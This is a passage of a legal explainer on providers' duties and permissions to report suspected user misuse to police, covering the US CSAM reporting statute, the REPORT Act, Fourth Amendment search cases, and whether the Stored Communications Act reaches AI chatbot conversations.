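# Provider duties to report suspected serious misuse to law enforcement

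## What a duty to report is

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user who had described gun violence to its chatbot, ChatGPT, but did not tell the police. In February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Must a company tell the police if it suspects that one of its users may kill someone?

In most places, a provider does not have to report most crimes it suspects its customers of committing. Van Dort concluded in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that OpenAI did not break Canadian law by not reporting, and would not have broken American law either. But some laws require companies that run communications or computing services to report particular crimes by their customers, such as trading in images of child abuse. Legislators wrote these laws at different times for different industries, and they are now drafting the first ones with AI companies in mind. Public debate about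 these laws often confuses several obligations that work quite differently.

### Five obligations and permissions

A *duty to report* is a legal obligation to tell an authority about suspected misuse by a user without being asked. The best-known American example, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes reports on to the police.

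A *permission to disclose* allows a provider to report to the authorities but does not require it to. Providers need this permission because privacy law would otherwise forbid the disclosure. The Stored Communications Act, the main US statute on stored emails and messages, generally bars providers from giving their customers' communications to the government. An exception in 18 U.S.C. § 2702 applies when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Whether the Act applies to chatbot conversations is unsettled.

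A company makes a *referral* when it uses such a permission and chooses to go to the police. In September 2026 a Florida woman wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a written-threats charge. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) use the case in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* to show how much a permission leaves for the company to decide. They read 27 public documents from six large US AI companies and found none that set out which specific facts determine whether the company makes a referral.

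One statute can contain both a duty and a permission to report. Section 2258A uses "shall" for CSAM offences that are already apparent and "may" for those that someone seems to be planning, so a provider can choose whether to report signs of a planned offence.

A *duty to answer a demand* arises when the state orders a provider to hand over information. US police get the contents of private messages mainly by warrant, and a provider that receives one has to comply or contest it in court. Regulators make demands too. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the company is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). In these cases an official already suspects something and seeks evidence, whereas a referral begins with the company's own suspicion.

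A *duty to monitor* is an obligation to search users' content for wrongdoing. A law that made an email company scan every attachment for known CSAM would impose one. Section 2258A expressly does not require companies to monitor users or scan their messages. This matters constitutionally because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies, and a company that searched because a statute forced it to might count as an arm of the government. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court answered this concern by writing that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" (quoted in De Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*).

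*Incident reporting* means telling a regulator about a serious failure or harm involving one's own system. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have given AI developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. Such a report describes the developer's system and need not name any user.

### The common-law starting point

In common-law countries, where judges have built up much of the law case by case, an ordinary person or company generally has no duty to report someone else's crime. A neighbour who overhears a plan for a burglary can legally keep quiet about it, and so can a telephone company that learns of the plan.

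English law long recognised misprision of felony, the offence of concealing a serious crime or failing to reveal it. According to Shannonhouse's *Misprision of a Federal Felony*, the offence is more than 700 years old and its name dates from 1557. Most American states have since abolished common-law crimes. A few states have their own misprision laws, and some punish silence about a felony that has not happened yet, but prosecutions are extremely rare, according to CriminalDefenseLawyer's *Misprision of Felony*.

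Misprision of felony is still a federal offence, but silence alone is not enough to commit it. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *24.1 Misprision of Felony (18 U.S.C. § 4)* (2026), prosecutors must prove that someone committed a federal felony, that the defendant knew of it and knew it was a felony, that the defendant failed to notify a federal authority, and that the defendant took some action to hide the crime. The instruction states, "Mere failure to report a federal felony is not a crime." Other federal courts may not all require active concealment. The First Circuit, which covers much of New England and Puerto Rico, said only that "many circuits" had read the law as requiring it.

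The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Sullivan* (2025) applied the offence to a technology executive. In 2016 hackers downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people from the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, did not report them. He and his staff tracked down the hackers, and Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement that relabelled the theft as authorised security research. A jury convicted Sullivan of misprision and of obstructing a federal investigation into Uber. The appeals court upheld both convictions, reasoning that a contract signed afterwards could not make the break-in lawful.

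A company that bans a worrying user without reporting them falls well short of this offense. Unless the conversation is itself a crime, no felony has happened yet, and nobody at the company knows that one will. Closing the account also doesn't hide anything from the police.

Tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, offers a more promising exception for anyone who wants to hold such a company responsible. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his clinicians that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and he later killed her. Her parents sued. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 states that now impose a duty of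 this sort on therapists, 17 that only permit a warning, and four that do neither. This duty to protect is wider than a duty to report, since Poddar's clinicians had notified the campus police, who questioned him and let him go.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, the law professor Eugene Volokh called it legally plausible for courts to extend the therapist's duty to AI therapy apps, since state judges created the duty and can develop it. Lior favours a narrow version for AI companies generally but admits large obstacles. Even trained therapists predict violence poorly, chatbot users often name no victim, and a company with millions of users would make many false reports. British Columbia sued OpenAI on this kind of theory in September 2026, and Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, noted that no court had yet applied the duty to an AI company.

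### Seven questions to ask of any regime

Reporting laws differ along seven lines, and the table shows how far apart two of them can be.

| Question | Federal misprision | Therapist's duty in California |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the law bind? | Everyone | Psychotherapists |
| Which harms count? | Any federal felony already committed | Serious physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim |
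| What degree of knowledge triggers the duty? | Actual knowledge of the crime, and that it is a felony | A serious threat that the patient has communicated |
| Who receives the report? | A federal authority | The intended victim and the police |
| How fast? | "As soon as possible" | No fixed deadline |
| What penalty follows silence? | A fine or up to three years in prison, if the person also hid the crime | Damages, if the victim or the family sues |
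| What protects a good-faith mistake? | Nothing in the section itself | Permission to disclose on a good-faith belief that the threat is serious and imminent |

Most disputes are about the *trigger*, meaning the facts and the degree of knowledge or suspicion that set off the duty. If the trigger is too low, the authorities receive more reports than they can handle. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). If the law requires actual knowledge, a company can escape the duty by not looking. De Mello Barreto and Lior both raise this worry, though Lior expects courts to have little patience with deliberate blindness.

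Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, fears instead that making AI companies liable for what they fail to report will push them into more surveillance of private conversations. The two predictions fit different triggers for the duty. A company has a reason to know less if it is liable only for failing to report what it actually knows, but a reason to read everything if it is liable for failing to report what it should have known. The second kind of duty comes close to a duty to monitor, even if the statute doesn't call it one.

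Deciding which harms count also involves deciding how imminent they must be. Cheon and colleagues compared the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act with the federal rule on medical privacy and California's rules for therapists. All three require serious harm, some form of urgency, and a judgment made in good faith or on the facts. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim. Cheon and colleagues would relax the urgency requirement in narrow cases, because a user who has obtained a weapon and scouted a location may not have mentioned a date. The drawback is that the police would hear about more people who would never have done anything.

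Who receives the report affects how much harm a mistake does. Van Dort proposes a tipline modelled on NCMEC's, with a panel of experts to screen reports before police visit anyone. That would take borderline decisions away from companies, but it would add a step in cases where a delay of hours matters.

A *safe harbour* protects a provider that reports in good faith from lawsuits, but it does not protect the user. Someone who was writing a thriller or venting may still face an investigation and may never learn what prompted it. Cheon and colleagues found no company that said it tells users after referring them to law enforcement.

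### What each kind of provider can see

A company can report only what it can see, and on this point the industries differ a great deal.

A *carrier*, such as a telephone network or an internet access provider, transmits communications without storing or selecting them. It has data on which subscriber connected, when, for how long, and often what they connected to. Most of the internet content it carries is encrypted.

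A *cloud host* rents out storage and computing power. It has the customer's account and payment details, and it can measure how hard the machines are working. It could often open the customer's files too, but customers do not expect it to, and some hold the encryption keys themselves. A host may notice little, as the Uber breach shows. The hackers used valid keys they had found in Uber's code to reach data that Uber kept on Amazon Web Services, and to a host, a login with a valid key looks much like a login by the customer.

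A *social media platform* sees far more, since people write posts for others to read. Companies already scan and moderate them, and other users complain. Private messages can be another matter. WhatsApp encrypts them by default, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them. (European law puts cloud storage and social media in one category, the *hosting service*, which stores information that users provide, at their request.)

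A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. When it runs its own chatbot, its systems receive the user's words, usually as unencrypted text, and write the reply. Cheon and colleagues describe how an automated system can flag a conversation, after which staff read it and the company decides whether to refer it to law enforcement. A threatening email has a recipient who can call the police, and a public post may have thousands. Nobody except the company's reviewers sees a threat typed to a chatbot, so if they don't report it, probably nobody will. This seems to be the best argument for treating AI developers differently from other providers. The lack of a human audience is also why people confide things in chatbots that they would not post.

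Diab argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that AI providers lack the context to tell when a threat is real. A therapist has usually met the patient and can ask more questions later, whereas a reviewer has only a transcript and perhaps some earlier ones.

Some developers see even less. Many sell access to their models to other businesses, which build products with them. The developer may then receive a prompt without knowing who typed it, and the business that knows the customer may never read it. If the model runs on the user's own device, the developer normally sees neither the prompt nor the reply.

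## The duty to report child sexual abuse material

People who want AI companies to report dangerous users often take 18 U.S.C. § 2258A as their model because it produces more reports than any other American duty on internet companies. Providers filed more than 21 million in 2025. The evidence in these cases is usually a picture that is illegal in itself, and software can recognise copies of it. This explains much of the duty's success and most of the difficulty of extending it to other kinds of misuse.

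### What the statute requires

The duty applies to every "provider", a term that covers electronic communication services and remote computing services. Until 2018 the section named both explicitly, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, while a remote computing service offers the public storage or processing over a network. Together they include telephone and internet carriers, email companies, cloud hosts and social media platforms.

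An AI company that lets customers upload files and have a model process them seems to fit the second description. The Stored Communications Act uses the same two terms, so the doubt about whether that Act covers chatbots applies here too. Still, the large AI companies file reports, and Congress assumes that they must. In a letter to Elon Musk's company xAI, Grassley (2026), the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked about the reports it was "required to provide" under § 2258A.

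A company must report when it has actual knowledge of facts that show an "apparent violation" of certain federal laws on crimes against children, such as those against making, distributing or possessing CSAM. The violation need only be apparent, so the company does not have to decide whether a jury would convict. A company that should have known of such facts but did not has not broken the law by failing to report.

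Companies mostly learn of CSAM on their services by matching hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that an algorithm computes from a file, and two different files are very unlikely to produce the same one. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021) describes Google's process. Lawyers trained a team of employees to recognise CSAM under the federal definition. The employees viewed suspect images, and Google stored the hashes of those they confirmed as CSAM. Its systems then compared these hashes with those of files that users uploaded. A match could generate a report automatically, before anyone at Google had opened the user's file.

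The provider must report to NCMEC's CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible", with no fixed number of hours. The report must contain the provider's contact details and the facts it knows. The U.S. Code leaves nearly everything an investigator would want to "the sole discretion of the provider", including the user's email and IP addresses, the time of the upload, a location, the images and the surrounding messages. A company can therefore comply by filing a report that doesn't help police identify a suspect.

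NCMEC reviews the report and must make it available to one or more law enforcement agencies, in the United States or abroad. Since December 2025 it has also had to pass on all supplemental data in the report. The section allows police to use the report to investigate and prosecute, but generally bars them from disclosing its contents to others.

A provider that "knowingly and willfully" fails to report faces a fine, which the Attorney General enforces. A companion section, § 2258B, protects providers from liability for reporting and storing the material, unless they act recklessly or commit intentional misconduct. Without this protection, a company that sent CSAM to NCMEC might risk being charged with distributing it.

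### What changed in 2024

The REPORT Act, formally the U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), amended the duty in May 2024.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes a provider must report | CSAM offences | CSAM offences, child sex trafficking, online enticement of a child |
| How long it must keep the reported content | 90 days | One year |
| Maximum fine for a first failure | $150,000 | $600,000, or $850,000 for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users |
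| Maximum fine for a later failure | $300,000 | $850,000, or $1 million for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users |

The longer retention period helps police, who could previously take three months to reach a report and find that the provider had already deleted the evidence. The fines are still small for the largest companies.

The new offences change the duty more than the fines do. Enticement means persuading or trying to persuade a child into sexual activity, and it often consists entirely of conversation. An adult can ask a child's age, offer a gift and suggest moving to another app without writing a sentence that is illegal on its own. A list of hashes cannot detect this, so a person or software has to judge what the exchange means, much as a reviewer has to judge whether a chatbot user is serious about a threat. The Act allowed NCMEC to issue guidelines on what to look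 for but did not require companies to follow them.

Reports in the new categories rose steeply. Platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Reports of enticement reached 1.4 million that year, more than double the 2024 figure. NCMEC considers the higher trafficking count a more realistic picture of the crime, which companies previously did not have to report.

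Many of these reports were poor, however. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC told Grassley that nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on enticement and trafficking had "consistency and quality issues" and that police could not pursue many of them. Those 1.2 million were most of the reports NCMEC received in the two categories that year. NCMEC also found quality problems in more than 143,900 of Snapchat's enticement reports. Police gave feedback on some of Snapchat's reports and judged over 80% of those impossible to act on. Meta (2026) replied that it was disappointed by NCMEC's description of its programme. Still, two of the world's most experienced reporting companies struggled when the duty expanded from images to conversations.

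### Why the law compels reports but not searches

Section 2258A does not require companies to scan for CSAM. A scanning requirement would presumably catch more offenders, but Congress has a good constitutional reason not to impose one.

A private company's search falls under the Fourth Amendment only if the company acted as the government's agent. The leading case on this question is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned federal rules that required railways to test some employees for drugs and authorised them to test others. The government accepted that the railways acted as its agents when they carried out the compulsory tests. The Supreme Court held that they also did so when they carried out the optional tests, because the government had encouraged, endorsed and participated in them.

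A statute that forced every provider to scan every file would be a lot like the compulsory drug tests. Each scan could count as a government search without a warrant or any suspicion of the particular user. Defendants would then ask courts to exclude the images and whatever the police found by following them up, so a law meant to increase convictions could reduce them. Section 2258A avoids this because the duty to report begins only once the provider knows of an apparent violation.

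Defence lawyers reply that companies hardly have a free choice about scanning. Congress fines companies that fail to report and protects those that do, and NCMEC supplies hashes to those that want them. The court in *Skinner* itself treated government encouragement as enough. *NCMEC CyberTipline Reports and the Fourth Amendment* (Phoebus, 2026) lists cases in which federal appeals courts have nonetheless refused to treat Google, Microsoft, AOL and Yahoo as government agents. In 2025 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled the same way on the messaging app Kik. According to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken By ECSPs To Rout Out*, the defendant had not shown that NCMEC took part in Kik's decision to use PhotoDNA, Microsoft's image-matching software. Wisconsin's Supreme Court agreed in 2026 that statutes which may encourage searches "are not enough to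 make Google an agent of the government", Courthouse News reported.

These rulings depend on the companies having decided for themselves to search. The defence argument gets stronger the harder Congress or NCMEC pushes them to scan and the more precisely it tells them what to look for.

Legal problems can also arise after the company has finished its own search. In 2013 Walter Ackerman sent an email with four images attached. AOL's filter matched the hash of one image, blocked the email and sent all of it to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four images. The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), written by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a governmental entity because it had legal powers that no private person has, including the power to receive and view CSAM knowingly, and because as much as 75% of its budget came from the federal government. Gorsuch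 added that even if NCMEC was not a governmental entity, it had acted as the government's agent.

AOL had matched one file and opened none, so the analyst's search also went further than AOL's. Under the private search doctrine, the government may repeat a private party's search but not extend it. Gorsuch did not think his ruling would hinder investigators, writing that police with a hash match would "struggle not at all to obtain warrants", as Courthouse News reported. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2020), the Tenth Circuit nevertheless admitted the evidence because NCMEC had reasonably relied on the statute at a time when no court had yet called NCMEC a government actor.

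Luke Wilson had more success on appeal. In 2015, Google matched four of his email attachments to known images and reported them, classified as showing a sexual act involving a prepubescent child. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the attachments before a San Diego police officer viewed them without a warrant. The officer then described them in detail to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. A trial court convicted Wilson and sentenced him to 11 years in prison.

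The Ninth Circuit threw out the conviction. The officer had to open the files to learn exactly what they showed, because Google's label gave only the general type of image. A Google employee had previously viewed images that supposedly matched, but those came from another user's account, and the government had not proved that the files were exact duplicates of them. A California appeals court had ruled the opposite way on the same four images a year earlier.

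American courts still disagree about whether police need a warrant in this situation. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require one, while the Fifth and Sixth do not, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. Wisconsin's Supreme Court sided with the Fifth and Sixth in January 2026, in a case about a 16-second video that Snapchat's software had flagged. The court found a "virtual certainty" that police would learn nothing significant beyond what the software had revealed, according to the opinion on FindLaw. In a June 2026 brief to the US Supreme Court, PPSA (2026), a privacy group, called the questions in such cases "exceptionally important".

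Police can generally view a reported file without a warrant if an employee of the provider viewed it before the company reported it. Otherwise, police in much of the country need a warrant first, which delays their work on every such report. Having staff view millions of abuse images is expensive for the company and distressing for the staff.

### What happens to the reports

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. It had received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Fight the New Drug, an advocacy group, reports that NCMEC warned that the drop from 2023 to 2024 did not mean less abuse, because the tipline had begun to let companies bundle reports of the same viral content. Comparing totals from different years can therefore be misleading.

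Companies sent all but about 170,000 of the 2025 reports. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the tipline, but just over 300 filed a report that year, and five of them filed more than three quarters of the total. Every provider has the same duty, so much of the difference in reporting presumably reflects how many users each company has and how hard it searches for abuse material.

At least for messaging services, most reports seem to come from voluntary searches, and the duty to report makes sure that companies pass on what they find. In December 2020, a change in EU privacy law stopped companies from voluntarily scanning private messages for CSAM. Reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, although the American duty to report had not changed. The drop lasted until a temporary exemption, which expired on April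 3, 2026, allowed scanning again.

About 77% of the 2025 reports concerned uploads from outside the United States, and NCMEC passes these to police in about 170 countries and territories. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. It marked more than 4.5 million as "informational", meaning that the company had supplied too little for police to act on or that the image had already gone viral. In more than 10% of company reports, NCMEC could not tell where the offence had taken place.

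For an April 2024 study of how these reports reach investigators, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed 66 people, including police officers, NCMEC staff and employees of online platforms. The officers' main complaint was that they could not tell which reports to open first. Of two reports that looked alike, one might lead to someone who was abusing a child and the other to nothing. Platforms left important fields blank, often because they had assigned too few engineers to the reporting system. Some reported viral jokes and memes without marking them as such. When a company did not state whether an employee had viewed a file, officers had to assume that nobody had and apply for a warrant.

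The study partly blamed NCMEC's own technology, and The Verge's *Tip line that guards against child sexual abuse images may struggle* repeated its warning about the extra load from AI-generated images. The Fourth Amendment also limits the remedies. NCMEC is wary of telling companies what to search for, because its instructions might turn their searches into government searches. Interviews can't show how common each failing is, but they explain why more reports need not mean more rescued children.

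NCMEC told Grassley in March 2026 that only 4% of the dating app Grindr's 111,000 reports in 2025 contained usable location information. It also said that TikTok routinely reported material unrelated to child exploitation and, when NCMEC complained, replied that it had higher priorities and could not commit to a date for fixing the problem. None of this clearly broke the law. The statute punishes a company for failing to report but leaves the quality of the report to the company's discretion, so a company worried about penalties has an incentive to report everything and spend little on the details.

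Publicity seems to have had more effect than the statute. Grassley wrote to eight companies in April 2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), by August NCMEC had told him that all eight had significantly improved their reports. Grindr resubmitted about 7,000 old reports with better location data and promised to redo another 54,000. The committee had an interest in announcing a success, and its summary gives no count of arrests or of children found.

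### Reports from AI companies

OpenAI filed 947 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. It filed 126,597 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The number rose 79-fold in the first year and about 69% in the next.

The figures are counts of reports, not offenders. OpenAI may file several reports on one user or image, and it includes follow-up reports in the total. According to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, it reports requests for CSAM as well as uploads, so a report does not necessarily mean that the model produced anything. More users, more products that accept images and better detection would each raise the number even if the share of people misusing the service stayed the same.

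xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025. NCMEC at first judged over 90% of them useless to police because they said so little about the user. Its staff visited xAI's headquarters and eventually took the matter to X Corp., the related social media company, after which xAI resubmitted all its past reports with fuller information. xAI had already filed another 127,000 by the time the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire* summarised its reply in June 2026. Its reports now include the prompt behind a generated image where there is one.

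Amazon's reports came instead from scanning data that it had gathered from the public web to train its models. Before training, it compared the data with known CSAM, and it reported 1,098,047 possible matches in 2025. NCMEC found that police could act on none of them, because the reports identified neither a suspect nor a location. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company had deliberately designed the system not to keep such information. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying that, because of how it sourced the data, it did not have the information needed for an actionable report.

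After employees reviewed the files, Amazon (2026) told Grassley that 99.6% of the matches were false positives. It had confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and it withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports. It gave NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed files so that NCMEC could at least try to get the material taken down. Amazon now has people check a match before it files a report.

This episode distorts the most quoted statistic on AI and child abuse. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some link to generative AI, but 1.1 million of those came from Amazon. The categories NCMEC lists for the remainder add up to about 330,000. Some 145,000 reports concerned users who put an existing CSAM file into an AI tool to alter or engage with it, more than 30,000 concerned users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to create new CSAM, and over 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed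 AI-made CSAM. In 133,000 reports, the reporting company had not explained how AI was involved.

OpenAI and xAI were able to improve their reports because they could describe the user involved. A company that finds CSAM in training data usually knows only where it downloaded the file, so it can report little that is useful under a law designed around customers.

### The British version

Canada and Australia also require providers to report CSAM, and Britain has passed a law to do the same. Section 66 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media, messaging and search services to run systems that report any child sexual exploitation and abuse content they detect to the National Crime Agency (NCA), a police body. Companies based abroad need only report content with a link to the UK. Companies also don't have to report content that they already report to a foreign body under an existing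 arrangement, so the big American platforms should not have to report everything twice.

The Act counts content as detected when the company becomes aware of it, whether through its own systems or a complaint, which is close to the American trigger. Section 2258A leaves the details of the report to the company, but the British Act lets ministers specify what a report must contain and how quickly it must arrive. It also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give false information in a report. Britain has no equivalent of the Fourth Amendment, and under the Act the regulator, Ofcom, can order a service to use approved technology to find CSAM and can thereby impose a duty to monitor.

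Parliament left ministers to decide when section 66 would take effect. The section was not yet in force in March 2025, when the Act's main duties on illegal content began, so a company should check the commencement regulations before treating it as binding.

### Attempts to extend the model

Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to apply § 2258A's design to other crimes. In 2015 the Senate Intelligence Committee added a section to its annual intelligence bill that would have made internet companies report "any terrorist activity" they actually knew of. The section's sponsor, Dianne Feinstein, cited the CSAM law as the precedent. Technology companies and civil liberties groups objected that the bill did not define terrorist activity. A CSAM image is illegal whoever posts it, whereas a video of an armed group may come from a recruiter, a reporter or a relative of the dead. Companies unable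 to tell these apart would report all of them. Senator Ron Wyden blocked the bill over this section, and the committee removed it. Feinstein and Richard Burr reintroduced it as a separate bill that December, after the shooting in San Bernardino, California, and it lapsed without a vote.

The See Something, Say Something Online Act, versions of which Senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn introduced in 2020, 2021 and 2023, went much further. It would have required companies to report to the Justice Department "suspicious transmissions", public or private, that helped or promoted a violent crime, terrorism or a serious drug offence. The drafters borrowed from the suspicious activity reports that banks file. The duty would have covered transmissions that a company reasonably should have known about, not only those it actually knew about. A company that failed to report could have lost its protection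 under Section 230, the law that generally shields platforms from liability for what users post.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that companies would respond by monitoring private messages and reporting lawful speech in bulk. The bill's should-have-known trigger gave them a reason to do this, and the bill set no penalty for reporting harmless messages. None of its three versions got out of committee.

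The Cooper Davis Act came closest to passing. It is named after a Kansas teenager who died in 2021 after taking a counterfeit pill containing fentanyl that he and his friends had bought through Snapchat. The bill, proposed by Senators Roger Marshall and Jeanne Shaheen, would have required providers with actual knowledge of certain drug sales on their services, including sales of fentanyl and counterfeit pills, to report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). It followed § 2258A closely, including the statement that providers need not monitor anyone. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in July 2023.

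Civil liberties groups raised two main objections. The first was that drug dealers use slang and emoji, as do teenagers joking with each other. A company would have to guess which messages were about real sales, whereas it can identify known abuse material with a hash match. The second was that reports would go directly to a police agency, without a clearinghouse like NCMEC to screen out mistakes. Critics also feared that a passage about providers who "deliberately blind" themselves to drug sales would cover services that encrypt messages so that the services themselves cannot read them. Supporters answered that dealers were openly selling lethal pills to children, and that a company that knew about a sale should have to report it. The full Senate did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended in January 2025.

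## Telephone and internet carriers

Section 2258A applies to telephone and internet carriers as well as websites, but a carrier rarely knows what its customers are sending, and much of telecoms law exists to keep it from finding out. Carriers transmit everyone's communications, and people would speak less freely on the telephone if the company might listen in and call the police. The law therefore makes confidentiality the default, and a carrier that wants to report a customer needs an exception that allows it.

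In the United States, the Wiretap Act of 1968 protects communications in transit. It forbids telephone companies to monitor calls at random, except to check equipment and service quality. Congress extended this protection to email in 1986, as ITPro's *What is the Electronic Communications and Privacy Act?* describes. The same legislation included the Stored Communications Act.

Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado, both former federal prosecutors, explain in Lawfare why Congress worried about leaving stored messages unprotected. Customers might avoid the new services, companies might then stop developing them, and outsiders would find it easier to read other people's messages. Most importantly, the right to privacy would gradually erode.

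### What the Stored Communications Act permits

Section 2703 of the Act covers "required" disclosure, when the authorities demand information. Section 2702, titled *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, covers anything a provider discloses on its own initiative.

Section 2702 bars a provider from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' messages to anyone. It also bars the provider from giving the government other customer records, such as names, addresses and login times. The ban covers only services offered to the public, so it does not apply to an employer that runs an email system or a chatbot for its own staff.

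Two exceptions allow a provider to report a danger of death or serious physical injury. Section 2702(b)(8) covers the contents of messages, and § 2702(c)(4) covers other customer records. Congress created the emergency exception in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and at first required a reasonable belief in an immediate danger. In November 2002 it loosened the test for message contents to a good-faith belief and dropped the word "immediate". A provider that honestly misjudges a threat is therefore fairly well protected, and the Act gives it a defence if the user sues.

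A third exception, § 2702(b)(7), lets a provider give the police message contents that appear to relate to any crime, whether or not anyone is in danger, but only if it obtained them inadvertently. An engineer who finds stolen card numbers while repairing an email account could report them. A company would struggle to call a discovery inadvertent if it used software to look for crime, which is how AI companies find most dangerous conversations. To report a user for writing fraudulent emails that its software detected, a company might have to rely on the user's consent, perhaps given in the terms of service, or on an exception for protecting its own rights and property.

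Under all three exceptions, a provider "may" disclose but does not have to, even when the police ask for help in an emergency. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data in response to one. Some of the other nine may have concerned accounts that did not exist or dangers that OpenAI did not find credible. In the same period, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, which are made through legal process such as search warrants. Emergency requests rose to 28 in the first half of 2026.

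These figures leave out referrals that OpenAI made unprompted. The Justice Department must tell Congress each year how many accounts it received data from under the emergency exceptions. It must also summarise the basis for disclosing message contents in investigations that it closed without charges. State and local police, who presumably receive many of the reports about threatened violence, have no such duty, so nobody knows how often companies use the exceptions or how often they are right.

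The emergency exception for contents also covers disclosure only to a governmental entity, so a company that warned the intended victim by forwarding the user's messages would need some other exception. Reports to a private tipline of the kind Van Dort proposes would probably need their own exception too, like the one for CSAM reports to NCMEC. The Act defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local body, so an American company that wants to send a Canadian user's messages to Canadian police may have to go through an American agency or find another legal basis.

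A permission in the Stored Communications Act does not rule out a duty under another law. In 2018 the California Supreme Court rejected Facebook's argument that the word "may" let it ignore a valid subpoena even after a user had consented to disclosure. The consent exception lifted the federal ban on disclosure, and the subpoena compelled the company to hand over the material. By the same reasoning, a legislature could probably require companies to report the emergencies that § 2702 now lets them report. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, propose amending the Act to make clear that key exceptions are permissive.

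### Does the Act cover conversations with a chatbot?

As of mid-2026, no reported court decision had directly answered this question, according to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026). The answer depends on whether an AI developer provides an electronic communication service, a remote computing service, both or neither.

The Act defines an electronic communication as a transfer of writing, images, data and the like, and does not mention a second person. Pell and Salgado argue that a chatbot prompt therefore qualifies even though only a machine processes it. On that reading, the lack of a human recipient does not prevent a chatbot from being an electronic communication service. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, adds that courts have treated the data that passes between a browser and a website as electronic communications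 for more than 20 years. They have disagreed more about which of that data counts as contents, but they have included search queries, which closely resemble prompts. She would protect the model's replies as well.

The second category, remote computing, may fit better, since a chatbot processes what the user types and usually stores the conversation. A company can belong to both categories. In a 2010 case, a federal court in California treated Facebook and MySpace as communication services for unopened messages and as remote computing services for opened ones. Panellists at a privacy conference agreed that many chatbots probably fall into both categories, according to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*.

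Federal investigators seem to assume the Act applies. A Homeland Security agent seeking a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data cited the Act's rules for both kinds of provider in his affidavit. Pfefferkorn reads this as a sign of the government's position, though she admits the agent may simply have reused his template for email warrants. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI.

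There are two serious arguments against coverage. First, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*, the Act does not apply when the government seeks records from a party to the communication. A shop that receives a threatening email can show it to the police because the shop is the recipient. If a chatbot's user is writing to the company that runs it, the company is also a recipient. Second, a federal court in New York held in 2005 that receiving information from customers through its website did not make the airline JetBlue a provider under the Act. However, JetBlue used its website to sell flights, whereas an AI developer sells the processing itself.

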